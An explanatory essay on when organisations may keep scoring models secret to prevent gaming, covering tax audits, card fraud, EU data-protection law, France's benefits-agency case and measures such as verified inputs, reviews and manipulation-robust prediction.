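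### Why fraud investigators want secrecy

A bank might block any card payment above €500 to a shop the customer has never used. This would stop a thief who tries to buy a €1,200 laptop there with a stolen card. But a thief who knows the rule can buy three €400 phones from different shops instead, with almost no extra effort. Once thieves know about it, the rule loses most of its protective value but still blocks honest customers who want a laptop.

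In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) collect arguments that the risk of gaming justifies secrecy, then criticise them. Card companies hide their fraud detection methods and often change them. The American tax authority keeps secret the formula it uses to pick returns for audit and the score each return receives. Judges have accepted its argument that people who knew their scores could learn to lower them and escape an audit.

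Automation makes gaming more harmful. An interviewer who notices that every candidate has started wearing a suit can stop giving credit for suits, but a model gives the same result for the same data until someone changes it. A trick that works on a model also works wherever the organisation uses it, rather than affecting only one official's decision.

Secrecy can deter even people who cannot change their data. Suppose a town has 800 shops and 200 restaurants, and the tax office can audit 50 of these 1,000 businesses. A shop could gain €1,000 by hiding income and a restaurant €2,500, but a business that gets caught pays €30,000. If the office picks businesses at random, each has a 5 percent chance of an audit, so the expected penalty for cheating is €1,500. That is enough to deter the shops but not the restaurants.

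The office therefore starts to audit only restaurants. Shopkeepers stay honest as long as they still believe they face a 5 percent chance of an audit. Once they learn that the chance is zero, all 800 can cheat safely. Cofone and Strandburg trace this argument to the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt.

Some officials stretch this reasoning very far. When journalists asked about a device that tracks mobile phones, a police spokesperson in Baltimore County, Maryland, declined to disclose even the legal requirements for using it, because that might reveal how the police used it.

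### Three tests for a claim about gaming

Cofone and Strandburg think organisations exaggerate the danger. In their view, disclosing an input leads to harmful gaming only if the input is loosely tied to what the organisation wants to know, people can alter it easily enough to make it worthwhile, and the change causes a wrong decision.

One example is a model that looks for drug couriers among airline passengers and counts a last-minute ticket bought with cash as a warning sign. Such purchases are only loosely linked to smuggling, because people also buy late tickets to attend funerals. A courier can avoid this warning sign by booking two weeks ahead with a card, but he is still carrying drugs, so the police would be wrong to let him through.

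It is harder to say how easily traffickers could change the way they buy tickets. Cash leaves fewer traces, and couriers may not know their travel dates two weeks in advance. If these advantages matter enough, traffickers will keep buying late tickets even after they learn about the rule. The police have a plausible reason to hide this input, but the strength of that reason depends on how drug trafficking works, and outsiders can't easily check what the police say about that.

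A borrower's record of paying debts on time is fairly closely tied to whether she will repay the next loan, which is what a lender wants to know. She can improve that record only by paying her bills for months or years. If she does so purely to raise her score, she probably becomes a safer borrower anyway. A bank that hides this input prevents very little gaming and withholds useful advice from its customers.

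An input that people can't change is safer still to disclose. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer who prefers tall applicants for a job stocking shelves because they don't need a stepladder. A short applicant who learns this can't make herself taller, but she can point out that she would be faster at stocking the lower shelves.

An alteration also has to be more burdensome for some people than for others, as with the training course that only strong applicants found worth taking. An employer who asks her staff which of them would work hard as a supervisor learns nothing, since they can all say yes. If she announces a promotion and watches who works hard, a lazy employee may manage a few weeks of effort and then slack off, so she would learn much more from several years of good performance.

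Cofone and Strandburg expect models with many inputs to be especially hard to game, because a person may have to change several things at once and know how the model combines them. This is plausible for an applicant who has one try, but less so for groups who compare results or anyone who can test entries on the live system.

### Cases the tests handle badly

The tests are about people who want a favourable decision for themselves, and Cofone and Strandburg think such people can rarely falsify the data. Organisations often get data from third parties, and when they ask an applicant for a fact, she can already tell that it probably affects the decision. Cofone and Strandburg say that Canadian banks can disclose mortgage inputs such as income and employment because these are "features that cannot be gamed".

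The assumption that an input is hard to change is too optimistic if staff enter the figures. The European bank's loan officers and Colombia's local officials could change such figures without any effort from the people they scored. An organisation therefore has to check who enters an input before concluding that it is hard to change.

The tests also work poorly for the tax office. A shop can't easily become a restaurant or the reverse, so the tests seem to allow the office to announce that it audits only restaurants. That announcement would do harm because shopkeepers would know they won't be audited. Cofone and Strandburg count avoiding known police checkpoints as a kind of gaming, but the shopkeepers don't need to avoid anything or alter any input.

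Rather than keep the model secret, the office would do better to audit 28 shops and 22 restaurants, chosen at random within each group, and announce the policy. A shop would then face a 3.5 percent chance of an audit and an expected penalty of €1,050, slightly more than it could gain by cheating. A restaurant would face an 11 percent chance and an expected penalty of €3,300, also more than it could gain. Publishing the policy would help because the higher risk can deter restaurants only if they know about it. A real tax office would have to guess at these gains and would want a wider margin for error.

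Card fraud is a better case for secrecy. The size of a payment is only loosely related to theft, and a thief can easily change it to get a payment on a stolen card approved. The bank is therefore right to hide the €500 limit. But it could still disclose that its model looks for stolen cards and how often it blocks honest customers, since a thief can't use either fact.

The same is true of the outcome a model predicts. A parole board may want to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime, but use a model that predicts rearrest for any offence. A prisoner who learns this can't change the board's choice of outcome, but she can object that police also arrest people for minor offences, and that they arrest more people in some neighbourhoods than others.

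### Is there a right to game a bad model?

If the prisoner can't get the board to change the model, she might lie instead. Suppose she isn't violent but has a drug addiction, which makes another arrest likely. If she hides the addiction, the model will underestimate her chance of rearrest and the board will release her. Her lie leads to the right decision, because the board only meant to detain violent people. Cofone and Strandburg call this error correction rather than gaming. They say the same about job applicants who alter their names to avoid a model's bias against their race or sex.

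One could go further and argue that people have a right to game a model that treats them unfairly, at least when they can't appeal. This is persuasive for the job applicant, who only removes information the employer should have ignored. It is much less persuasive for the prisoner, because she decides for herself whether the model treats her unfairly. A violent prisoner with the same addiction can tell the same lie, and the board can't tell them apart.

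A right to game the model would also be most useful to people who know how it works and are willing to enter false information. Foster families, for example, gained from inflated scores only if their caseworkers were willing to enter them. An appeal avoids these problems because someone else checks the facts. But a person can only appeal effectively if she knows what counted against her, so some of the reasons for a right to game are also reasons to tell people more.

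### When the organisation has something to hide

An organisation that warns about gaming may have other reasons for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg examine this possibility in their 2026 article, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, but has interests of its own, and the principal can't see how well the agent is doing the job. A benefits agency acts on behalf of the public, and the article argues that banks and employers do too, to the extent that the law forbids them to discriminate.

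The organisation pays to improve its model, but the model's mistakes mostly harm other people. It may therefore put too little effort into the model, or concentrate on the errors that would embarrass it. For example, newspapers report it when a court releases someone who reoffends, but few people hear about a defendant detained for no good reason. If the model is poor or biased, secrecy protects the organisation from criticism. The organisation is unlikely to admit that it wants secrecy for this reason, so it may cite the risk of gaming instead.

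Cofone and Strandburg want organisations to start by disclosing how often a model refuses deserving people and accepts undeserving ones, and how these rates differ between social groups. They call this the model's error profile. Nobody can use it to cheat, since it doesn't reveal what to change.

They presume that a model is hard to game if it makes few errors of either kind. They imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering for ten hours a week, it will rarely hire the wrong person, and few people would volunteer for that long just to get the job. If it requires only ten hours in total, the rule will be easy to game, but it would work poorly even if kept secret, because many applicants will already qualify for unrelated reasons, such as a court sentence.

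They allow for exceptions. If only members of one gang use a certain hideout, the police can identify members very accurately by watching who goes in. Once the gang finds out, it can move or invite outsiders to parties there. An organisation with an accurate model could keep such an input secret if it explained why disclosure would so easily make the input less predictive.

Cofone and Strandburg think that gaming hardly matters when a model wrongly accepts and wrongly refuses many people, because a person who changes her data to satisfy it may well be one of those it would have wrongly refused. They see the use of such a model as a warning sign in itself, though a rough model can be acceptable as a cheap first step before a proper review.

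Gaming is a more serious worry for models of middling quality, and the balance of a model's errors can suggest whether an agency's worry is sincere. Suppose a benefits agency pays many people who don't qualify, but says it must keep its model secret so that such people can't game it. The agency apparently wasn't very worried about undeserved payments when it designed the model, so its concern now looks like an excuse. The concern is more believable from an agency that rarely makes undeserved payments and wrongly refuses many people. But disclosure would also do more good there, because more people have errors to correct.

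A difference in accuracy between groups is the strongest sign that further disclosure may be warranted. A model that is right 90 percent of the time overall may be right 97 percent of the time for one group and 65 percent for another. In that case, Cofone and Strandburg would presume in favour of further disclosure and leave the organisation to justify the difference.

They are similarly suspicious of trade secrets. A company may need secrecy to recover the cost of inventing a model before competitors copy it. But a public agency that builds its own model has no competitors, and a company that builds one to order can include the cost in its price.

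### Measuring the errors

Drawing up an error profile requires knowing which decisions were right. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that this is difficult and suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly or checking how past decisions turned out.

Suppose a benefits agency's model flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims for inspection, and inspectors find fraud in 300 of them. To estimate how much fraud the model missed, the agency checks 300 of the other 9,000 claims at random and finds six cases, or 2 percent. This suggests that the model missed about 180 cases, but with only six found in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 390. The agency needs a larger sample before it can say whether its model is good or mediocre.

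The error rate also depends on whether the agency reports it as a share of the people flagged or of all honest claimants. Of the 1,000 people the model flagged, 700 were honest, which is 70 percent of those flagged but only about 7 percent of all honest claimants. Both figures are correct, and they can differ widely when fraud is rare. The 2026 article criticises PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen, for having over 99 percent false positives. This seems to be the share of its predictions that were wrong, so it doesn't show what share of places without crime the software flagged.

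A model's error rates can differ between groups without bias or neglect. Suppose a bank's model sorts applicants into high and low risk, and the bank refuses everyone rated high-risk. In both groups, half of the high-risk applicants would default, as would a tenth of the low-risk ones. If 20 of every 100 applicants in one group are high-risk, the bank refuses 10 of the 82 who would have repaid, or 12 percent. If 60 of every 100 in the other group are high-risk, it refuses 30 of the 66 who would have repaid, or 45 percent. The second group has far more reason to complain, even though a high-risk rating means the same chance of default in both. People applying Cofone and Strandburg's test would be right to question this model, and the bank might have a good answer.

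The presumption that accurate models are hard to game is riskier in fraud detection. A secret model may be accurate because nobody has adapted to it yet. The rule about payments over €500 might catch most thieves until they find out about it. Cofone and Strandburg treat such cases as rare, which is reasonable for hiring and lending, but card thieves are always looking for ways around the rules.

Finally, an organisation that calculates its own error profile has the same reasons to flatter itself that made its claims about gaming suspect. It could, for example, count a refusal as correct whenever the applicant didn't appeal. Someone independent has to choose the sample and decide what counts as an error.

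### What European law gives the person affected

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, and the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what explanation she was owed of why a model counted against her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to challenge certain automated decisions, and the court reasoned that she couldn't use that right without understanding the reasons for the decision.

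The company therefore had to tell her which of her data it had used and how, and giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court added that a company must explain its decision even when its model is complicated. If the Austrian court confirmed that the good score Dun & Bradstreet had sent her differed from the assessment behind the refusal, the company also had to explain the difference.

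The Court also held that a country cannot decide in advance, as an Austrian law had, that access is generally excluded whenever it would compromise a business secret. The court or authority that sees the disputed information has to weigh the interests in each case. The same applies to other people's data, which was at issue because a court-appointed expert had wanted the woman to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

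The ruling does not deal with gaming. A company that feared gaming could ask for the same kind of weighing, but it couldn't simply refuse to explain anything. The GDPR also lets countries restrict the right of access by law for purposes such as preventing crime, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A fraud investigator would have a better chance than a lender of relying on such a law.

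The right to this explanation also applies only to automated decisions. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can count as one if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A score that only helps an official choose whom to check may fall outside this rule if the official really makes up her own mind.

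A right to an explanation also does not guarantee that a person will get one. An Austrian court had already decided in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman too little, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and she was still in court more than five years later.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to judge creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Developers must tell the organisations that use such a system what it is for and how accurate it is. Those organisations must tell people that they are using it, and anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. These duties do not require anyone to publish weights or code. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring also excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

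Under the Act as adopted, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest, so the actual start date depends on the outcome of that proposal.

### France's benefits agency publishes its code

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores benefit recipients to decide whom to check. In October 2024, 15 organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, and ten more joined in January 2026. The lawyers' union Syndicat des avocats de France, one of the claimants, explains in *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) that they are contesting both the extent of the surveillance and its discriminatory effects.

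CNAF had refused to disclose the code it was using. On 15 January 2026, it published the code of a newly introduced model, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights group behind the case. Five days later, the agency sent the court a brief that still defended keeping the current code secret, according to a later filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026). It is hard to see what secrecy could still have protected once that code was public.

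The old model, from 2018, was still secret. On 28 January the group asked for the model's code, because that version was in use when the dispute began, but it had received no answer by its February filing. An agency has little reason to fear that people will game a model it has stopped using, unless the new one closely resembles it. People the old model selected for checks still have an interest in knowing why.

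One complaint shows how Cofone and Strandburg's tests could help in such a case. The claimants argue in their main brief that the agency targets single-parent families and so discriminates by sex. A single mother who wanted to avoid a check would have to invent a partner, which could cost her more in benefits than she would gain. Hiding this input would therefore prevent little gaming but make it harder for single parents to object. The claimants also say that CNAF acknowledged the model's discriminatory effects in an internal 2025 study, which is the kind of evidence that should trigger further disclosure under the 2026 proposal.

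The court had not ruled when the claimants made these filings. Solidaires (2026), a trade union federation, reported that the claimants expected a hearing that spring and wanted the judges to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The new model gives France a chance to test whether publication leads to gaming, but the agency's usual figures won't be enough to tell. Cnaf (2026) reports that it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. If detected fraud falls after publication, claimants may have learned to avoid checks, or fewer of them may be cheating.

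Random checks would give a clearer answer, because a claimant can't avoid them by changing her data. If fraud became more common among randomly checked claimants whom the model rated low-risk, that would suggest some people were using the published code to escape attention. The agency already has another reason to consider such checks. In November 2025 a working group of its ethics committee noted that the Council of Europe had been urging public bodies since 2017 to abandon targeting models, and thought a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid (Cnaf, 2025).

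## How can a tool be explained without making it easy to manipulate?

France's benefits agency published its model's code, but organisations have other options between secrecy and publication. They can give different people different information, choose inputs that are hard to falsify, monitor how staff enter data, let staff disagree openly with a score, or train the model to account for some manipulation. Each measure stops only some kinds of gaming.

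### Telling different people different things

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg want organisations to start by publishing both a model's error rates and the share of each social group that gets a favourable decision. A bank can calculate these shares even if it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. It would still know, for example, if it had refused 20 percent of one group and 60 percent of another. Cofone and Strandburg think policymakers might well ban the use of an important model if the organisation has no error figures for it.

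An organisation can then disclose more in stages, depending on what the early figures show. It could describe its method in general terms, say where its data came from and whom they represent, or release the code with sensitive lines removed. The invented bank's code, for example, might show that a blank debt field counts as zero without showing how much each euro of debt matters. General descriptions are the safest to release but the least useful. A company can truthfully write that it considered fairness without revealing whether its data favoured one group.

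Details that would help people cheat can go to someone who checks the model on the public's behalf, such as an independent auditor, an expert agency or a court that keeps them confidential. But these checkers have their own interests. An auditor may go easy on a bank that pays it, and a government agency may struggle to be impartial about another part of government. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore use expert agencies mainly to check private companies and look closely at who funds the auditors. They also note that a checker may need to understand both lending and statistics, which few people do.

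Eddie Copeland, then a director at the British innovation foundation Nesta, drafted its *10 principles for public sector use of algorithmic decision making* shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Under these principles, public bodies would instead publish every input, so that people could check whether a model used their religion, or inferred it from their names, and whether they found the data acceptable. Where publication is undesirable, as in fraud detection, auditors would get the same details.

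For a loan score, publishing the inputs reveals little, because the application form already asks for most of them. For card fraud, both proposals would probably send the sensitive inputs to auditors only. They differ more on who must justify secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg put that burden on the organisation, while Copeland's draft leaves open who decides that publication is undesirable, so an agency could use the exception whenever it wanted. A list of inputs is easier to produce and object to than an error rate. The man who asked SCHUFA what his flat had to do with his finances needed only the list. A public body could reasonably publish both the list and the error rate.

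Nesta's draft also gives auditors a "sandbox", an identical copy of the model in which they can try out made-up cases. This is a good way to test a model, but the people who enter real data should not have one. The European bank gave its loan officers roughly the same thing when it let them rescore a customer as often as they liked.

Bell, Stoyanovich and Nov (2023) suggest in *Algorithmic Transparency Playbook* that companies worried about their intellectual property could reveal only three to five factors out of many. That makes it harder to copy the whole model. It does less to prevent gaming, because a loan officer needs only one factor that she can change. Bell and colleagues answer the objection that transparency invites manipulation by pointing out that people manipulate secret systems anyway. Some job applicants, for example, add keywords in white text that only the software will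 read. Bell and colleagues also hope that openness will build enough trust for good-faith dialogue. People do manipulate secret systems, but disclosure could still increase manipulation, and a loan officer who trusts the score still has a reason to manipulate it if it affects her bonus.

Nobody has tested any of these schemes against full publication or full secrecy, and staff who see scores every day will probably work out before long what any of them withholds.

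### Choosing inputs that are hard to fake

The officer at the invented bank can lower an applicant's debt figure because she types it in. She couldn't if the bank took the figure straight from a credit bureau. At the European bank, the parts of the rating that officers could not alter barely changed after a rejection. But bureaus make mistakes and miss some debts, such as money borrowed from relatives, so the bank still needs a way to correct the figure. It should ask for a document for each correction.

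Self-reported facts are a weaker basis for a score. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an Indonesian study in which a census asked about flat-screen televisions. In a later survey, people under-reported owning one by 16 percent, apparently to seem poorer. The paper also cites research on programmes run by corruptible officials, where adding indicators of poverty can make targeting worse because eligibility becomes harder to verify. This counts against the idea that a model with many inputs is automatically safer.

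Ghani, who had seen school districts hide a model from teachers, suggested replacing a pupil's maths grade with a percentile, which ranks the pupil against others. Whether that works depends on the comparison group. If the model ranks pupils within a class, a teacher who adds ten points to every mark doesn't change their ranks. She can still raise the ranks of the few pupils she is worried about, but other pupils' ranks then fall. Ranking within a class also hides whether the whole class is failing. If the model ranks pupils across the district, it can detect a failing class, but a teacher can again improve all her pupils' ranks by marking generously.

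He also suggested using the change in a pupil's grades since the previous semester. A teacher could produce an improvement by marking harshly in autumn and normally in spring, and a pupil who has always done badly would show no change. Ghani offered these as early thoughts and conceded that some such inputs would still be open to gaming, while others would make the model harder to understand.

His more promising idea is to pick inputs that people can improve only by doing the right thing. If a police officer stops using unjustified force to get a lower risk score, the department has what it wanted. But this works only if the records are accurate. Officers who report their own uses of force can lower the count by not filing reports, so the department needs another source, such as video.

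### Watching how the data change

Berg and colleagues found that loans scored more times were more likely to default, so the European bank could have used its neglected log of scoring attempts as a warning. It might have sent a reviewer every application that ended just above the cut-off after more than two attempts. The extra attempts would have justified a review but would not have proved manipulation, because officers also rescore loans to correct honest mistakes.

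The warning would become less useful once officers knew about it. An officer who knows the invented bank's formula can work out on paper that debts of €5,000 will pass, then enter that figure on the first try, so the log shows only one attempt and nothing suspicious. Under a stricter rule, the bank would calculate the score only once, after the officer submits the data, and would require a document and a colleague's approval for any later change. Customers whose officer mistyped something would have to wait longer.

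A bank also has to choose which files to check. Say it receives 1,000 applications a month and has time to compare 50 with the original documents. In 100 of the applications, someone changed a figure after a refusal. If the bank picks at random, each file has a 5 percent chance of being checked. If it uses 30 checks on the changed files, their chance rises to 30 percent, and the other 20 checks still cover about 2 percent of the rest. It shouldn't use all 50 on the changed files, because an officer who lied on the first attempt would then run no risk of a check.

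Berg and colleagues conclude that banks must either remove the skewed incentives or have robust ways of detecting false data. A bank that removes the incentives may lose business, because not all of the extra loans made under volume-based pay in Agarwal and Ben-David's experiment were bad.

### A second person with nothing to gain

Many banks leave loan officers' bonuses unchanged but give someone else a say in lending decisions. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) examines 76,372 mortgage applications at a major European bank. Loan officers' pay depended on volume, which gave them a reason to overlook problems. They could approve safer-looking applications themselves. Riskier ones went to a risk manager on a fixed salary, who read the documents and questioned the officer by phone or email but never spoke to the customer. One risk manager turned down applicants who wanted to buy an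 old house in obvious need of repair, because nobody had budgeted for the work.

In May 2009 the bank extended these reviews to more loans. Among the loans that now needed a review, the odds of default within two years fell by almost 60 percent compared with loans for which the rules had not changed. Defaults were also lower on the side of the new boundary where reviews were required. For mortgages worth 90 to 100 percent of the property's value, customers with a rating of 5 needed no review, and 4.36 percent of them defaulted. Customers with a rating of 6, which indicates higher risk, needed a review, and only 2.54 percent defaulted.

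Officers could have changed the data to keep their worst cases away from the risk managers, which would have exaggerated the benefit of a review. The bank had kept the figures officers first entered, so Berg could sort the loans by those instead. The estimated reduction in defaults was then only slightly smaller, at 2.9 percentage points instead of 3.3.

Because the officers in this study still entered the data themselves, the results support having someone without a bonus make the decision, but only indirectly support taking data entry away from people who gain from it. Reviews also add salary costs and usually a day or two of waiting. The risk managers refused about one application in five, though Berg's rough calculation suggests that the refused loans would have lost the bank money.

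Reviewers can also encourage exaggeration. In small business lending, where loan officers proposed inflated ratings to get past internal control, Brown and colleagues found that the reviewers expected this and partly reversed it. If reviewers lower every rating, an honest officer's clients suffer because other officers inflate theirs, and she may start inflating ratings too.

### Letting staff disagree openly

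Suppose the invented bank's applicant, who scores 44, starts a job next week that pays €2,600 a month instead of €2,000, which would raise her score to 50. The officer knows this, but the form asks for current income. If the officer can't override the score, she may enter 2.6 and feel that she has done nothing wrong. If she can, she leaves the income at 2, records that she has seen the new contract and asks for an approval. The applicant gets her loan, and the records used to train the next model stay accurate.

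Risk managers' judgement worked this way at the bank in Berg's mortgage study, since it changed the decision but not the rating. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini, 2015) adds some support from a randomised trial at a bank that lends to small businesses. Its credit committees became more productive when they had a score alongside what they knew about the client, and lending became more profitable. The committees worked harder even when they only expected a score. But neither study compared staff who had an override with staff who didn't, so it's unclear how much falsification an override prevents.

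Staff will use an override only if it is quicker than requesting the foster-care agency's exceptional rate. It might require just one sentence and an attached document. It also has to carry some consequence, or a loan officer with a sales target will use it for every applicant. The bank could leave overridden loans out of the officer's bonus, or have a colleague on a fixed salary approve them.

Managers will need patience to judge whether the overrides are any good. If an officer overrides the score for 40 applicants and 8 percent of comparable borrowers default, about three of hers can be expected to default. Chance alone would produce six or more defaults about one time in ten, so six would not show that her judgment is poor. A manager who reprimands her after the first few defaults will teach her to go back to changing the income figure instead of overriding the score.

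### Training the model to expect manipulation

An organisation can also set its model's weights to allow for how people will respond to the model. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. Lenders in Kenya often choose borrowers based on how they use their phones, and some borrowers have learned which habits help them get loans. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it inferred about them.

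Their method requires an estimate of how hard each habit is to change. They assume that every further change costs a person more than the last, so that changing a habit by d units costs ½ × c × d², where c is large for stubborn habits. A person who knows that each unit is worth β will keep going until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which gives

change in behaviour = β ÷ c

To estimate c, the researchers randomly offered people small rewards for single habits, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call that week. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones.

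They then trained two kinds of rule. The standard kind used the lasso, like the Colorado child-protection model, and assumed people's ordinary habits wouldn't change. The standard rule for guessing income subtracted about 0.4 cents for each text a person sent and added about 0.6 cents for each call made. With c at 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls, a typical person who knew this rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only about one more call.

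If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the rule could be adjusted for it. Gaming does harm because people differ in how well they do it, and someone who is good at it then looks like someone with a high income. People near the top of the range found it twice as easy to change their habits as those near the bottom. The robust rule therefore cut the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters, but the weight on calls by only about an eighth.

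In the last stage, people could receive payments, such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned which kind of rule each person faced and whether the person saw the formula, along with a calculator for trying out different habits. When people saw the formula, 75.4 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 38.5 percent when they did not. This is unusually direct evidence that disclosure helps people game a rule.

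The table shows the typical gap, in dollars, between what people received under a rule and what they should have received given their actual income, test score or other trait.

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust rule | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Showing people the standard rule increased its error by 23 percent. For an organisation that went from a hidden standard rule to a published robust one, error would rise by only 9.3 percent. Publishing the robust rule increased its own error by about 11 percent, so the method reduced the error added by transparency without eliminating it. When people could see the formula, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.495).

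Dropping every input that people can easily change would be less work, but it discarded useful information when Björkegren and colleagues tried it in simulations. A phone's average battery level, for example, was easy to manipulate but was among their best predictors.

However, all the predictors were weak. Phone habits explained only about 3 percent of the differences in people's incomes, and a model with better inputs might gain either more or less from this method. The robust rule also does slightly worse if nobody manipulates anything, with an expected error of 3.74 against 3.66. Estimating the costs of manipulation took months of experiments. As a cheaper substitute, the researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. According to a 2026 appendix by Björkegren and colleagues, rules based on these guesses achieved most of the predicted improvement for income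 but none for intelligence.

The method suits people who change their own habits better than it suits a loan officer. It assumes that larger changes are harder to make, which is probably false for an officer who only has to type in a number. A bank could still reduce the weight on debts that officers enter, but it would lose useful information about honest applicants. It could avoid that loss by taking the debt figure from a credit bureau.

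### A disclosure plan for the loan score

The invented bank should secure its data before it decides what to disclose. It gets debt figures from the credit bureau, and a colleague on a fixed salary checks income against a payslip. The officer sees the score only after the data are complete. Any later correction needs a document and the colleague's approval, and the system logs it. With these controls in place, the bank can be fairly open about how the tool works.

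| Who | What they receive | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | What the score predicts and leaves out, how many borrowers default at each score, the main reasons in each case, and how to request an override | She works out the formula and coaches applicants |
| Applicant | The figures the bank used, the main reason for a refusal, a change that would have reversed it, and how to correct an error or appeal | She moves a debt into someone else's name |
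| Auditor | The formula, cut-off, code, past loans, the log of changes and overrides, and a test copy of the model | The auditor overlooks faults to keep the bank's business |
| Public | The purpose, the inputs, error and refusal rates by group, and how and when someone last checked them | The error rates are partly guesswork |

The officer doesn't get the weights, because she can do her job without them and they might distract her, as they distracted people pricing apartments. But the tool has only two inputs, so she will probably work out the weights within a few weeks, and the bank should plan as if she already knows them.

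The refused applicant learns that she would have got the loan if she had owed €5,000 instead of €8,000. This gives her a target, and European law may entitle her to this kind of explanation. But she could also meet the target by moving €3,000 of debt to her brother without paying any of it off. If her recorded debts drop by exactly that amount a week later, the bank can ask how she paid them off, though an honest applicant will have to answer the same question.

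A regulator could choose the auditor and have the bank pay, so that the bank can't threaten to hire someone else. The published error rates are harder to correct, because nobody knows whether the people the bank refused would have repaid. The bank could find out by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants just below the cut-off and accepting some extra defaults. The bank would still know little about applicants far below the cut-off.

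None of this helps with debts that no bureau records. An applicant may mention that she owes her brother €3,000, and an officer who wants the sale may decide not to pass it on. The omission won't appear in the log because nobody typed anything.
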